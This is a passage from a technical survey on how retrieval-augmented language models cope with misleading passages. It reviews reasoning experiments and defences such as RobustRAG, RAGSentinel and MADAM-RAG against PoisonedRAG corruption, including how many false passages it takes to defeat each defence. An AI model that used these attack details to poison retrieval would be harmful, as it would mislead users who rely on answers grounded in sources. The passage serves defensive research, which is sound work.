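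Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model gives the new answer a probability of 0.2. Its only information about the source is that half of such sources are right 95% of the time and the other half 65%, which averages to 80%. By Bayes' rule, a statement from this source multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20 = 4, which raises the new answer's probability to 0.50. The model may also correctly infer from the surprising claim that the source is probably one of the less accurate ones, which lowers the source's expected accuracy on later statements to about 76%. But if the model then uses the 76% to weigh the same statement, the odds grow only by a factor of about 3.1, and the new answer's probability rises only to 0.44. The model keeps its old answer because it has counted the claim's implausibility twice, once when rating the source and again when weighing the claim.

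Chain-of-defensive-thought tells the model not to use its memory, InstructRAG lets the model choose whether to use it, and Astute RAG has the model write its memory down as a passage that other passages can override. Writing it down makes conflicts between memory and sources visible, as in the Jason Lee example, but the model could still favor a mistaken memory that it states confidently over a single true passage.

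### What developers ask of their own models

Developers also publish general guidance on how their models should treat retrieved material. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude may trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, tool outputs and attached files have no authority by default, so models should treat instructions inside them as information, not commands. Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule.

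The rule about commands applies to the pyramid passage, which only ordered the model to give a wrong answer. It doesn't help with the claim about 1.5 million books, because that passage contained no command to refuse. For factual claims, the constitution relies on Claude's judgement of the source, and scepticism towards poor websites will sometimes lead Claude to reject a claim that is right.

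## Reasoning before answering

Users can prompt a model to compare its sources before it answers, but many newer models reason at length without being prompted to. Their developers trained them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, which is the text that comes before the answer. This training usually doesn't use source labels. Whether the reasoning makes a model less likely to adopt a false claim depends on how it handles the claim in that text.

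### Checking a claim or explaining it

One altered passage says officials met in Russia to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. A model might recall that the ministers met in Budapest, which is in Hungary, and reject the passage. Or it might reason that a meeting in Russia makes sense because Moscow led the alliance, and become more confident in the false answer.

The first chain of thought brings in a fact that conflicts with the passage. The second only explains why the passage is plausible, which is weak evidence that it is true, because an attacker will choose a plausible falsehood. A model with more room to reason can do either, so we need experiments to find out which it does more often.

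### The same models with thinking on and off

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) tested Qwen3 8B and Hunyuan 7B, two small models whose thinking mode can be switched off. Its benchmark, SciAux, has 6,828 multiple-choice questions from ScienceQA, a set of school questions on subjects from physics to figures of speech. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading snippets of about 35 tokens each. The prompt gave one or two snippets, without naming a source for them, followed by the question and the options.

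The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen3, off | Qwen3, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Two helpful | 90.6 | 96.9 | 80.7 | 91.6 |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2 | 94.9 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| One misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

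Two misleading snippets lowered Qwen3's score by 19.2 points with thinking on and 11.5 with it off, and Hunyuan's by 20.6 and 6.5 points, respectively. Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm from misinformation.

Thinking still gave higher accuracy in every row except Hunyuan's last, where accuracy was 1.1 points lower. Turning thinking off to protect Hunyuan from misleading text would raise its accuracy by those 1.1 points in the worst case, but lower it by 13 points when the prompt contained no snippets. The models' accuracy fell further with thinking on partly because it started higher.

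The larger loss also doesn't show that thinking made the models easier to mislead on questions they could already answer without it. Without snippets, Qwen3 answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in both modes and another 10.9% only with thinking. Even if the misleading snippets spoiled every answer in the second group, at least 8.3 points of the 19.2-point loss with thinking on must have come from the first. By the same reasoning, at least 10.4 points of the loss with thinking off came from the first group. The extra loss with thinking on could therefore come entirely from harder questions that the model answered correctly only with thinking. For Hunyuan, such questions made up 20.5% of the total and could account for nearly all of the 20.6-point loss. Settling this would require tracking the same questions across conditions.

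The models were more accurate when they saw a helpful snippet alongside a misleading one. Hunyuan's accuracy rose by 12.1 points with thinking on and 4.7 with it off, while Qwen3's rose by 13.1 and 9.6 points. The larger gains with thinking on fit the idea that reasoning helps a model check one claim against another, although a helpful snippet can also supply the answer by itself.

SciAux measures accuracy, so it doesn't give a false-adoption rate. Its misleading snippets make general claims that the model has to apply, rather than stating an answer outright. For example, one question is whether a remark about a restaurant (nobody goes there anymore because it's too crowded) is an apostrophe or a paradox. The first misleading snippet wrongly defines a paradox as an exaggeration for emphasis. The second says that an apostrophe is a punctuation mark, which is true in another sense of the word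 and, if anything, steers the model away from the wrong option. A false definition may do more harm to a model that works through definitions than to one that answers at once, so these results may not carry over to passages that state a wrong date or name.

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the mistakes that thinking caused into types such as over-analysis and misapplied rules, but they took these mistakes from the condition without snippets. The classification therefore does not test their explanation that models rationalize misleading premises, although that explanation fits the results.

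### False premises in a chain of reasoning

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the intermediate reasoning steps. They collected 400 maths questions and had GPT-4 write correct equations for solving each one. GPT-4o-mini then introduced the kinds of errors people make, such as a changed number or a wrong operation. The prompt presented the false equations as usable for solving the problem.

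For instance, the second term of an arithmetic sequence is 2, the ninth is 30, and the question asks for the fiftieth. If *a* is the first term and *d* the difference between neighbouring terms, the right equations are:

second term = *a* + *d* = 2

ninth term = *a* + 8*d* = 30

fiftieth term = *a* + 49*d*

The correct equations give *d* = 4, *a* = −2 and a fiftieth term of 194. The false version gives the second term as *a* − *d* and the ninth as *a* × 8*d*, and puts a 53 into the third equation. A model that checks the equations against the definition of an arithmetic sequence can correct all three. If it corrects the first two but writes the third as *a* + 53*d* instead of *a* + 49*d*, it gets −2 + 53 × 4 = 210, which is wrong even though every later calculation is correct.

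Feng and colleagues tested eight models that wrote out numbered steps but were not reasoning models in the sense used here. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly in a first run without the equations. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models. For the last column, the prompt also included a warning that the user's input could be wrong, an instruction to correct any errors, and an example of a correction.

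| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |

The false equations reduced accuracy in all eight models, by 13% to 66% relative to the original. When the models were told to correct the equations, accuracy still fell by 10% to 72%. In a sample of 400 responses to that instruction, the models fully corrected the equations in 48% of cases, left some errors or introduced new ones in 35%, and made no attempt in 17%.

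The models may have been doing what the prompt asked. Telling them explicitly to follow the equations produced similar losses, of 16% to 65%. Because every condition used step-by-step reasoning, the study can't show whether the models would have done better or worse by answering directly.

The researchers inserted a valid correction at different points in the reasoning of three small Llama models and let the models continue. A correction at the first step roughly doubled the 11-billion-parameter model's accuracy with false equations, but accuracy stayed 13% below its original level. Later corrections helped less, and for the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth of the steps could be worse than none. Because the researchers supplied the corrections, the experiment measures how much a correction helps once someone has found the error.

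Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that began by correcting false equations. Its accuracy with false equations rose from 85.6% to 95.1%, while its accuracy without them fell from 98.0% to 95.3%. Adding the instruction to correct errors brought both figures to 95.7%. They describe this as nearly closing the gap, but the gap narrowed partly because accuracy without false equations fell.

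After training, the model announced a correction every time it saw false equations, and with the instruction about 80% of those corrections were right. The accuracy figures don't show whether it would also "correct" equations that were already right, a risk when a model has learned to open with an objection. Before training, GPT-4o-mini pointed out errors in only about 9% of cases, yet it answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. It must often have worked around the false equations without mentioning them, so its written reasoning understated its resistance to them.

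*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a related method that needs no training. The model checks each premise for wrong numbers, wrong relations and contradictions before it derives anything. It caught 89.8% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the true ones. Accuracy returned to its level without misinformation, but the researchers tested only one model, and misinformation had lowered its accuracy by only about 4 points. Mathematics also suits this kind of check because the question usually contains what the model needs to test a premise, unlike a question about the date of a treaty.

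### Errors in the model's own reasoning

The studies above put the falsehood in the input. Other researchers inserted errors directly into the chain of thought, as if the model had written them. In practice, a falsehood can enter the chain of thought when a model searches the web while reasoning, or when it copies a claim from a passage and stops treating it as someone else's.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. When asked, most of the models could tell that a chain of thought was empty rambling or dealt with a different question. They were much worse at recognizing one that addressed the right question but reached a wrong answer. When the researchers placed the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning,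 accuracy fell for every type, including those the models could easily identify. Larger models recovered from short irrelevant openings no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a more favourable result with nine open-weight models. They took chains of thought that led to right answers, changed them at one of five points, and let the same model continue eight times. In most conditions, nearly all the problems still had a majority of right answers.

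In one problem, the goal is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted a false rule that the difference is always 10. The model responded that the problem gave a different figure, restated the condition correctly and continued. It could make this correction because the question was still in its context.

The two experiments differ in how much correct reasoning they left in place. Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of the reasoning with text that the model had not written for that question, in some cases a complete wrong solution. Von Recum and colleagues usually altered a single step in a chain that was correct up to that point, and they used only problems that all nine models could solve. A claim that a model reads early and then builds on may be closer to the first case, while one false statement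 among several checked facts is closer to the second.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most of the insertions. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far without changing its content, the share fell to about 8% in what followed, and accuracy suffered more consistently than with any other change. Adding "Wait" early in the reasoning raised the share of logic problems with mostly right answers by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening, but by only about one point after a false fact. Most models already recovered well from false facts, so they had little room to improve.

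In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of putting a wrong description in the caption and at the start of the model's reasoning, using models that answer questions about images. Both placements substantially reduced accuracy in five open models trained by reinforcement learning, while closed commercial models were more robust. When the wrong description was at the start of the reasoning, some models chose the right answer even though their reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

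Adding a remark that the caption might be wrong improved accuracy when the caption was false and reduced it when the caption was true. This general warning made the models rely less on captions whether or not they were accurate. In the researchers' own training runs, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy on ordinary questions but made the models' reasoning agree less often with their final answers. Rewarding the models only for correct answers did not teach them to reason reliably about misleading text.

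### Longer reasoning and distractors

A model with more room to reason may look for a use for irrelevant text, even though it only has to leave the text out, which should be easier than handling a falsehood. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, inserted up to five sentences with irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were, to which the answer was always two.

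The models were almost always right with little or no reasoning, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In some chains of thought, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the probabilities, apparently to use all the information they had received. A model can build a justification for a false claim in a similar way.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning by requesting different amounts and, separately, by drawing five responses to each question and comparing the shorter ones with the longer ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest responses, but there was no such drop when the researchers requested different amounts. The model may therefore have written long responses because it was already confused, rather than made mistakes because it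 reasoned for longer. The Claude result is better evidence that reasoning itself did harm, because it appeared in both set-ups.

The effect also depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady in the apple-and-orange test, and it did better with a larger reasoning budget when the distractors were code. On several existing arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences, the models kept their high accuracy with longer reasoning.

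Retrieval questions can produce much larger losses. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on questions accompanied by distractors that a language model had written to resemble the question. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require facts from several documents, these distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0%, while a randomly chosen document lowered it only to 81.0%. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 77.0% to 72.4% with the question-like distractors. With distractors present, accuracy declined as models reasoned longer and used more tokens. The study did not run the models with reasoning switched off, so the losses can't be attributed to reasoning itself.

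To fix this, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information in its chain of thought, as well as for answering correctly. Qwen3 4B averaged 26.5% on three retrieval datasets with question-like distractors before training, 27.4% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 29.7% with the extra reward. The improvement was larger on other tasks, such as science questions. As with SOAR, the reward is for locating useful information, and the distractors contain no competing answer for the model to judge.

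### True passages that contradict memory

The helpful snippets in SciAux give a rough idea of whether reasoning also helps a model use true information. Two snippets removed 36% of Hunyuan's errors with thinking off and 50% with thinking on. For Qwen3, they removed 31% and 18%, but with thinking on it had few errors left to fix, and those were probably the hardest. All four percentages are net of answers that changed from right to wrong. They do not measure how often a model accepts a correction, because the snippets supplied background knowledge and did not necessarily contradict what the model believed.

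Yamin and colleagues came closer with hypothetical premises, such as one in which rain makes deserts expand. When a premise contradicted the model's prior knowledge, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, even when GPT-4o used a chain of thought or GPT-5 used its thinking mode. GPT-5 was almost perfect when the premise was irrelevant. Reasoning helped GPT-5 ignore an irrelevant premise but did not reliably help it replace one fact with another and reason from the new one.

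However, the premises were hypothetical rather than true corrections, so a model that resists the idea of rain spreading deserts fails the exercise but is right about the world. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training models to be factual may discourage them from following such premises. The same training might make them slower to accept a real update, but the experiment doesn't test that.

Liu and colleagues, in their work on checking premises, cite experiments in which models started with the right answer and thinking mode made them harder to talk out of it. They warn that the same resistance would entrench a wrong answer. Longer replies did help Qwen3 4B correct its mistakes in Lee's test, but the model received no new evidence, so it must have found the errors by working through the question again. It may not be as good at accepting a fact that it could never have worked out.

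The order of the reasoning could also matter. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticizes methods that first generate an answer from parametric knowledge because they lose what a correct passage contributes. A chain of thought that starts by recalling an outdated answer and then looks for reasons to doubt the passage could lose it too. Early correction helped in Feng and colleagues' study because the researchers knew which side was wrong. A model that learned always to start by correcting the passage would only be guessing that the passage was wrong.

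### The cost in tokens

The benefits of reasoning have to justify the extra computation it requires on every question, including the many for which the passages are reliable. A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, far more than a snippet in SciAux. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, thinking always made responses longer, and responses were longest when the snippets were misleading.

Von Recum and colleagues measured how much longer the chain of thought became when a model recovered from an error. The table shows the increase over the undisturbed chain of thought, not counting the inserted text. The middle column covers seven of the nine models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the last column shows the smallest model.

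| Insertion | Seven models | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 0% to 9% | 14% |
| Wrong step | 9% to 20% | 32% |
| False fact | 11% to 21% | 66% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | 21% to 74% | 146% |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 53% to 167% | 665% |

In a chain of 2,000 tokens, a false fact would add roughly 210 to 430 tokens in the seven models, and an irrelevant paragraph about 1,060 to 3,340. Irrelevant text usually added more tokens than a false fact, although the models recovered from both. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after almost any insertion, even a correct step, so its extra length is a poor measure of the effect of errors.

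Shortening the reasoning can also lower accuracy. Paraphrasing shortened the chain of thought by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models, and it lowered their accuracy more consistently than any other change.

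## Answering from isolated passages and combining the answers: RobustRAG

When a model reads all its passages together, one false passage can affect how it interprets the others, however long it reasons. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. Their method, RobustRAG, limits how much any one passage can contribute to the final answer. For some questions, they can therefore prove that a small number of false passages cannot make the answer wrong, whatever those passages contain.

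### One answer per passage

A search engine returns *k* passages, ten by default. The model receives the question with one passage at a time and answers it, or replies "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information. Irrelevant passages therefore don't affect the combined answer, provided the model recognizes them. A false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it.

Developers can also group several neighbouring passages and ask the model for one answer per group. Larger groups give the model more text for each answer but leave fewer answers to combine. With all ten passages in one group, the method becomes ordinary RAG.

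If the question has fixed options, software can simply count votes. Suppose an attacker gets *k*′ false passages into the results, pushing out the *k*′ lowest-ranked ones. Among the untouched passages, the winning answer has *w* votes and the runner-up has *r*. The false passages cannot remove votes, and they can add at most *k*′ to any other answer, so after the attack:

votes for the winner ≥ *w*

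votes for any other answer ≤ *r* + *k*′

If *w* − *r* > *k*′, then *w* > *r* + *k*′, so the winner still wins. For example, if six of nine untouched passages say that Mount Everest is the highest mountain and two say K2, one false passage can give K2 a third vote but cannot change the result. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. If the lead is exactly *k*′, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

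Even a result that provably will not change could be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only questions for which the researchers can prove that the answer stays correct no matter what up to *k*′ false passages say.

### Counting keywords

Simple voting fails on open questions because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's keyword version works in four steps:

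1. The software discards the "I don't know" replies, leaving *n* answers.
2. It extracts keywords and short phrases and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least min(0.2 × *n*, 3).
4. The model receives the question and the remaining keywords in alphabetical order, without the passages, and writes the final answer.

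Suppose eight passages each produce an answer, with seven naming Everest and a false one naming Mount Fuji. The threshold is min(1.6, 3) = 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. The software keeps "Everest" and drops "Fuji".

To certify an answer, the researchers sort the keywords from the untouched passages into three groups: those common enough to be kept in any case, those too rare to be kept even if every false passage repeats them, and those the attacker can choose whether to push over the threshold. They run the last step with every combination of keywords from the third group and certify the answer only if the model is right each time.

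This argument holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of false passages. Otherwise, an invented keyword could reach the threshold without support from a genuine passage. The published pseudocode does not check this condition, so an implementation has to add the check. With ten passages and the default settings, the threshold never exceeds 2, so two false passages with the same answer are always enough to put that answer in the final prompt. With five or fewer answers, the threshold is 1 or lower, and one false passage is enough.

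### Adding up probabilities

Keywords leave out too much of a long answer, such as a biography, so RobustRAG's decoding version combines the model's predictions from each passage one token at a time. Given each passage separately, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the software chooses the token with the highest total. Otherwise it uses the token the model would write without any passages.

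A probability cannot exceed 1, so *k*′ false passages can add at most *k*′ to a token's total. If the leading token is ahead by more than η + *k*′ among the untouched passages, its lead stays above η and the attacker cannot change which token is chosen.

The margin is zero for short answers. For biographies, another language model rated Llama 2 7B's answers at 71.8 out of 100 without the defence, 70.6 with a margin of 1 and 62.4 with a margin of 4. Raising the margin from 1 to 4 therefore lowered the rating by about eight points, while the guaranteed (certified) score rose by only about three, from about 39 to 42.

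### Results with one false passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of RealtimeQA and Natural Questions and used ten passages from Google Search for each question. The table gives percentages for RealtimeQA. In the last two columns, one of the ten passages is a PoisonedRAG text supporting a wrong answer.

| Model and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, one false passage | False-adoption rate |
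|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 69 | none | 16 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71 | 38 | 72 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | 62 | 37 | 56 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, undefended | 61 | none | 9 | 76 |
| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 64 | 34 | 64 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B, decoding | 61 | 31 | 60 | 3 |

With 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the keyword version's small gains in clean accuracy could be due to chance, but the protection against this attack is far too large for chance to explain.

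Mistral's certified accuracy of 38% is much lower than its 72% accuracy under attack because the certificate covers every possible false passage, including ones nobody has thought of. The most effective attack on these questions would leave accuracy between the two figures. Certification works better on multiple-choice questions because the software can count votes directly. Mistral's certified accuracy on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA was 71%.

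Users cannot find out whether their own question is certified, because the calculation requires the untouched passages and the right answer. Researchers can use it to evaluate the method on a test set, where both are known.

Certified accuracy also fell gradually as the number of false passages grew, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were false.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG with Mistral-7B. It calls the model at least ten times, but each call includes only one passage. Quan and colleagues later measured a larger slowdown, from about 0.5 seconds per question to 3.1.

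### When the minority is right

The voting proof shows that *k*′ passages cannot overturn a lead of more than *k*′ votes. It does not assume that those passages are false, so the defence also protects a wrong answer from true corrections. If nine pages name the former holder of an office and one names the successor, the vote returns the former holder.

The keyword version has a similar weakness. When all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is min(0.2 × 10, 3) = 2, so the software drops a fact that appears in only one passage, even if that passage is the only up-to-date one. If two passages name the successor, the predecessor's and successor's names both reach the final prompt, but without their counts, dates or sources. The model then has to choose between them, perhaps using parametric knowledge that is also out of date.

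With RobustRAG, a passage can correct the model's own memory much more easily than it can correct other passages. Without passages, Llama 2 7B answered only 2% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, but it reached 64% with the keyword version of RobustRAG. The passages must therefore have supplied the right answer to at least 62 of the 98 questions that the model got wrong alone. Xiang and colleagues did not separately test cases where a passage corrects other passages.

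Counting agreement treats every source as equally reliable. If seven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time give one answer, and a source that is right 95% of the time gives another, the single source should win. The seven multiply the odds of their answer by 1.5⁷, or about 17, while the single source multiplies the odds of its answer by 19. An ordinary vote would still go to the seven. Weighting votes by reliability could correct this if the weights were accurate.

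Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank and timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. They also argue that when false passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone, but this is only true if the person knows nothing about the sources. Someone who saw that an agency had corrected its own earlier statement would accept the correction, no matter how many pages still repeated the old one. Ignoring dates is reasonable on the open web, but in a company archive where outsiders can't alter them, it discards useful evidence.

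### Copies and answers spread over several passages

The guarantee depends on the number of false passages, not on how many sources they come from. If a news agency makes a mistake and four outlets reprint it, four passages are wrong, and a guarantee against one false passage no longer applies. Repetition already misleads ordinary models, and isolation makes copies harder to spot because the model processes each passage separately. Software would have to group or remove the copies first.

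Isolation also causes problems when no single passage contains the whole answer. The earlier question about the Oberoi family's hotel company needs two passages, and a model that sees only one of them cannot connect the family to Delhi. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions answerable from a single passage, and suggest splitting those that need several into simpler questions.

Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Mistral-7B and two newer models. When no passages were corrupted, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by an average of 18 points on HotpotQA, where answers draw on several passages, 8 points on Natural Questions, and 1 point on MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine questions. Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 73% to 57%.

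RobustRAG also gave less protection on HotpotQA. With one PoisonedRAG passage, the models adopted the false answer in 29% of cases, compared with 12% on Natural Questions and 7% on MS-MARCO. This may be because a false passage states its answer outright, while few genuine passages contain enough to answer the question alone.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent effect on HotpotQA. With RobustRAG, Mistral-7B's score rose from 55% to 57%, while Vicuna-7B's fell from 55% to 44%. The undefended Mistral was much less accurate than the one Quan and colleagues tested, so it may already have been combining fewer facts from different passages.

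### PRA-RAG: comparing sets of passages

Tan and colleagues' method, PRA-RAG, compares the passages before the model answers, so the model answers only once. In the main tests, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. An encoder turns each passage into a vector, and PRA-RAG joins the three vectors in each set into one. It then draws a ball around each set's vector, just large enough to contain more than half of all the sets' vectors, and chooses the set with the smallest ball. The model receives an average of the three chosen passages' vectors, weighted by their similarity to the question.

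This works only if most sets contain no false passage. With one false passage among eight, 35 of the 56 sets contain none. With two, only 20 do, so the guarantee no longer applies. A simple vote could still give the right answer with three false passages if the other five agreed. Tan and colleagues say that 20% of the passages in their tests were false, which would be 1.6 out of eight, so it is unclear whether the condition always held.

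The guarantee also limits only the angle by which false passages can turn the averaged vector, not how much they can change the answer. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under the PoisonedRAG attack, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are typically about 90 degrees apart, so the limit still allows a large change in meaning. To ensure that the chosen set contains no false passages, the researchers must also assume that the encoder separates genuine passages from false ones.

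The table shows Mistral-7B's results under the same attack, as percentages:

| Method | Natural Questions, accuracy | False adoption | MS-MARCO, accuracy | False adoption | HotpotQA, accuracy | False adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26 | 46 | 33 | 18 | 17 | 48 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 66 | 9 | 66 | 12 | 56 | 24 |
| PRA-RAG | 62 | 1 | 63 | 1 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest false-adoption rates, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, about 60% of PRA-RAG's responses were neither correct nor the attacker's answer, so they must have been other errors or refusals.

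GPT-5-mini, a newer model than the others in this comparison, adopted the false answer in 0% to 9% of cases when used with PRA-RAG, depending on the dataset. Its accuracy under attack was 43% to 59%. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, and RobustRAG took 26 to 27 in the same test.

### RAGSentinel: removing the outliers

Quan and colleagues developed RAGSentinel, which filters individual passages. It runs a separate encoder on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the results, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The geometric median is less sensitive to outliers than an average.

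The filter scores each passage by how much its direction differs from the directions of the geometric median and the passage's nearest neighbours. It discards the outliers and gives at most half of the retrieved passages to the model, which answers once.

The results in the table are averages over the same three datasets and three models as before, with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. The times are averages over the datasets.

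| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one false passage | False-adoption rate | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 75.9% | 50.0% | 43.2% | 0.5 |
| RobustRAG | 67.0% | 67.7% | 16.0% | 3.1 |
| RAGSentinel | 69.9% | 67.1% | 6.4% | 1.0 |

RAGSentinel reduced the adoption of falsehoods the most, but its clean accuracy fell by 6 points, partly because its filter always discards at least half of the passages. In the same test, Astute RAG adopted falsehoods about as often as RobustRAG, and its clean accuracy was about 8 points higher. RobustRAG's advantage over Astute RAG is therefore its proof rather than its average results.

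RAGSentinel also has a proof, but it requires stronger conditions. Quan and colleagues show that the filter keeps only genuine passages if fewer than half of the passages are false, the genuine ones cluster together, and the false ones lie far enough from that cluster. A developer cannot check the last condition for a new question without knowing which passages are false.

With two false passages among ten, Mistral-7B's false-adoption rate stayed below 14%, but with four or more it was higher than the model's accuracy. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and chose passages to evade parts of it. This raised false adoption only slightly, to as much as 11% on HotpotQA. However, these attackers had no access to the encoder, and they leave open how to defend against attackers who can query it.

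Quan and colleagues argue that asserting a falsehood leaves a trace in the encoder's internal state. But the filter only measures how far a passage is from the others, and a true passage that contradicts nine outdated ones might be as far from them as a false one would be. The filter would then remove the correction. The main tests included cases where a minority of passages was false, but none where the minority was true.

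### MADAM-RAG: a debate between documents

A minority answer can also be right because the question has more than one correct answer. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor with the same name. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) designed a method called MADAM-RAG to keep both answers and reject a false third one.

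Each document goes to a separate agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. Each agent then reads this summary with its own document and can defend or revise its answer. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds. With six documents, three rounds take 21 model calls.

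The table compares this method with an ordinary prompt containing all the documents. FaithEval questions have contradictory documents and one right answer, AmbigDocs questions have several valid answers, and RAMDocs combines ambiguity with false and irrelevant documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
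|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, ordinary prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The gains were large on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, where even the best system failed on about two thirds of the questions. With Llama, additional rounds of debate raised FaithEval accuracy by 5.3 points over a single round with the aggregator.

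Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of unequal support for valid answers, using Llama and 200 questions with two valid answers each. One answer always appeared in a single document, while the number of documents supporting the other rose from one to three. The ordinary prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, while MADAM-RAG's was more stable. None of the documents in this test was false.

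In a harder test, two correct answers were each supported by one document, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting a false one. Accuracy fell by 46% with both the ordinary prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also lost accuracy but remained the most accurate of the three however many false documents were added. This suggests that debate can sometimes preserve a true answer that a vote would discard.

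However, MADAM-RAG does not limit a false document's influence the way RobustRAG does. The agents are isolated only in the first round, and then each reads a summary based on all the documents. The aggregator also reads the agents' arguments, so one persuasive falsehood could change the whole result, and the voting proof does not apply. The false documents in these tests were made by swapping names in genuine ones, which can leave inconsistencies for the agents to find, so documents written to persuade would be a harder test.

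## Scoring sources before the model answers: filtering, reranking and attention

RobustRAG gives every passage one vote and MADAM-RAG gives every document an agent to argue for it, but neither uses information about who published the text. Software that has a credibility score for each source can use it to remove a passage before the model reads it, lower the passage's rank in the search results, give the answer drawn from it less weight in a vote, or reduce the model's attention to it.

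Suppose a patient forum scores 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of its posts correctly reports that two common drugs interact, a few weeks before any journal does. Another post recommends a useless cure. A filter that removes every source scoring below 0.50 blocks both posts. Both the false-adoption rate and the correction-acceptance rate for such sources fall to zero.

### Lowering a source's rank

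Reranking is less drastic, at least in principle. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon retrieve the 15 documents most similar to the question, calculate a new score for each, and pass the best five to the model:

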